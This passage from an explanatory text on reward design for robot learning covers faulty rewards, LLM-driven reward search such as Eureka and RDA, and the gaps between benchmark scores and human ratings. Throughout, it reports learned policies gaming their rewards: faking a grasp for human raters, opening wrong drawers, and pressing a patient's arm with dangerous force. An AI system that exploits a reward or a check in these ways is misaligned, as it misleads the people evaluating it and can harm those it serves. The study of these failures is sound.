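In another version, the arm picked up the brick but did not stack it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, a finished stack earns 1 per step, and a dropped brick earns nothing. Letting go then has a higher expected reward than holding on only if the arm succeeds more than 25% of the time, and a half-trained arm may not succeed that often.

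Popov and colleagues added a reward that rises from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approaches the other one. By the same calculation, this raises the required success rate to 50%, but it also leads the arm to move the brick to where letting go is likely to work. With this reward, the arm learned the whole task. The arm also learned from the success-only reward within a million steps when they started attempts at random points along successful ones.

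Human judgement can also make a reward faulty. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by learning systems, describes a 2017 experiment in which a system learned its reward from people's choices between video clips of a robot hand. People saw the hand from only one angle, and the system learned to place it in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on screen. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

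*CriticHack* describes a fault that is harder to notice because the success rate also improves. A robot had to open the middle drawer of several, and its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots. The researchers trained policies in simulation and tested them on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts for each row below.

| Policy | Opened the correct drawer | Failed and opened another drawer |
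|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on the repaired score | 18.3% | 10.8% |

The faulty part was the score the arm earned by moving an object that the instruction did not mention. Opening the wrong drawer looked like progress, so it scored far above the many attempts that achieved nothing. If training limits how far the policy moves from its starting point, the share of each outcome changes roughly as

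new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a larger β keeps the policy closer to the original. Suppose successes, wrong drawers and other failures make up 17%, 14% and 69% of attempts and score 0.6, 0.55 and 0.1 on average. With β = 0.5, their shares become about 31%, 23% and 46%. Wrong drawers become more common even though they score lower than successes, because both replace the low-scoring failures.

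The researchers fixed the score by redrawing each video with the other objects back in their starting positions, so moving them no longer raised the score. This works in a simulator that can redraw the scene, but would be harder for an arm that trains on real camera images. An engineer can still detect the problem there by tracking the success rate and counting each type of failure separately.

### Language models in the loop

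In 2023, *Eureka* automated the design loop with GPT-4, a language model that can write code:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each reward and measures its fitness.
3. It keeps the best reward and reports back how fitness and each reward term changed during training.
4. GPT-4 uses this report to write 16 revised rewards, and the process repeats for five rounds.

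The separate terms matter because a fitness score alone doesn't show why a reward failed. For example, a term that hardly changes during training may need a different scale or formula.

Eureka's rewards beat those written by the benchmarks' experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The comparison used PPO settings that suited the experts' rewards, which makes the result more convincing. But Eureka chose its rewards using the same fitness measure as the comparison. Each search also trained 80 policies. At three hours per policy, one search would take the connector arm ten days of continuous training, so this approach is practical mainly in simulation.

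Eureka's reports contain only numbers, so they don't show whether a robot pushed a package to its target or threw it there. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) adds a vision-language model that watches the policies. The system, RDA, splits the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from video, describes what went wrong and revises both the subtasks and the reward code.

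| Reward | Tabletop tasks: follows instruction | Tabletop tasks: success | Humanoid tasks: follows instruction | Humanoid tasks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 90% | 0.70 | 42% |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 87% | 0.47 | Slightly above 42% |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 74% | 0.25 | 8% |

The scores for following the instruction run from 0 to 1. On the simpler tabletop tasks, watching the robot added little, though only RDA learned to plug in a charger, the task most like the connector task. On the humanoid tasks, watching made a large difference to how the robot did the job, but not to how often it finished.

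In one run, the humanoid pushed a package with its torso. The reward for moving the package forward didn't depend on the hands, so RDA multiplied it by the weaker of the two hand contacts:

new reward = forward reward × min(left contact, right contact)

This reward fell to zero if either hand left the package. The robot learned to deliver the package every time within the first two rounds, but its score for following the instruction was only 0.30 at that point and rose to 0.68 in later rounds. The written instruction only asked the robot to "maintain contact", and the model added the requirement to use both hands. An engineer should therefore read the list of subtasks, because it becomes part of the goal.

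A second vision-language model, GPT-4.1, scored instruction-following, while GPT-5 judged inside the loop. Both come from OpenAI and may make similar mistakes, so these scores are weaker evidence than the success rates. RDA also had trouble when early and late subtasks conflicted. In a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it, much as Popov and colleagues' arm held on to its brick.

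### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Each of these papers used its own tasks, models and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, compared six methods under the same conditions. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward. Five of the six methods trained 40 policies per search, in five rounds of eight.

| Method | How it judges a reward | How it chooses what to revise |
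|---|---|---|
| Eureka | The benchmark's own reward or success signal | Keeps the best |
| RF-Agent | The same | Searches a tree of earlier rewards |
| REvolve | The same | Mutates and combines rewards in several separate populations |
| R* | The same | Keeps the best, swaps terms between rewards and refits their numbers |
| CARD | Does not rank rewards | Revises one reward per round, after checking that it scores recorded successes above failures |
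| RDA | A vision-language model's rating | Keeps the best |

The comparison covered 21 simulated tasks: ten tabletop tasks from Meta-World, five simple movement tasks from MuJoCo, four care tasks from Assistax and two humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. REvolve was the strongest overall and fell behind only on HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error. CARD, tested only on Meta-World and MuJoCo, did worse than the others, but by less than one might expect with about a tenth as much training.

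Rewards from the same model varied much more than the methods did. In one round of Eureka on a button-pressing task, the model wrote eight rewards that all passed the code checks. After a million steps of training on each, the best policy succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did. An engineer who tries one plausible reward and sees it fail therefore can't conclude that the task is too hard.

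The researchers next tested 30 design choices by adding each one to Eureka, RDA and CARD where it applied, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the saved policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the fitness measure
- showing the model the previous four turns of the conversation

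Neither term-by-term feedback, as in Eureka, nor a list of subtasks in the prompt, as in RDA, clearly helped. In Lee and colleagues' own tests on two tasks, however, adding subtasks to RDA had raised success from 83% to 100%. The tasks, the models or chance may explain the difference. With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, chance alone should make about one useless choice look helpful or harmful, so one of the four might not hold up in another test.

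After trying 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, the researchers added five simple choices to RDA. The resulting method beat RDA overall, including on tasks they had not used for development. A version that ranked candidates by the benchmark's reward instead of the video rating did best of all the methods.

Revising rewards over several rounds helped mainly on difficult tasks. With a budget of 16 rewards, results on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks were similar whether the model wrote all the rewards at once or over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once gave the worst results. Later rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms.

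The revisions also didn't bring the rewards closer to the ones supplied with the benchmarks. The researchers measured this with EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and is zero when two rewards have the same best policies. On Meta-World, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the supplied one was almost no help in predicting the fitness of the policy it produced. Searching for fitness can therefore find a reward that suits the learner but doesn't state the goal more accurately.

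### What the scores missed

Two of the researchers also watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each robot had completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
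| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The low correlations seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, because a robot arm could reach the patient and look right without the tool touching its target. They were stricter on HumanoidBench, where the benchmark rewarded upright, forward movement that they didn't consider walking or crawling. The engineer has to find out which measure is wrong before using either to guide a search.

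The humanoid rewards had loopholes. Nine of the 67 learned policies reached at least 75% of the reward needed for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that made the humanoid hop backwards or rock in place, and these earned comparable rewards. The scripts involved no learning, so the fault had to be in the reward.

The Assistax reward for scratching an itch had a more dangerous fault, as it gave a good score to a robot that pressed on its patient's arm with over 3 kN, about the weight of 300 kg. The robot did badly on a separate reward meant to represent the patient's preferences, but the search had not used that reward. A person or a vision-language model judging from video alone might also approve this behaviour, because video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing.

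Both raters helped write the paper, and only 24 clips had completion ratings from both. Those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.83. The raters agreed less, at 0.54, on whether the robot had done the task naturally. The exact correlations with the benchmarks could therefore change with other raters. The force measurement and the scripted humanoids don't depend on ratings.

The vision-language judge's ratings of poor policies were about as close to the benchmark scores as people's were, but on the best policies its average error nearly doubled to 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for people. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. Some camera views also hid the outcome, and the judge rated those clips anyway until a person noticed. The researchers recommend giving the judge whatever measurements the task depends on, such as speed. For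 a connector, that would include the force readings.

### What a search can be trusted with

People are poor at predicting which reward a learner can use, which is the case for automated search. Booth and colleagues' participants had trouble even when choosing just four numbers for a task on a small grid. Trying eight rewards and keeping the best removes the need to predict, and an automated search can repeat this far more often than a person would.

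Comparisons with human-written rewards probably overstate the advantage of a search, though. The search tunes its reward to the learner being tested, while a published reward may have been written for a different one, and Booth and colleagues found that rewards transfer poorly between learners. A fairer comparison would give an engineer the same simulator and 40 training runs.

The search can also improve only what its fitness measure covers. Eureka's humanoid threw the package because throwing counted as success, and it would still count as success in a better search with the same measure. An engineer should therefore apply Knox and colleagues' sanity checks to the fitness measure as well as the reward before automating the loop.

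For the connector, fitness could count an insertion only if the latch holds and the peak force stays below the part's limit. For the office, the search could discard any controller that leaves a zone uncomfortable for more than an agreed number of hours, then rank the rest by energy use. These limits don't have to be easy to learn from, because the search uses them only to evaluate finished policies.
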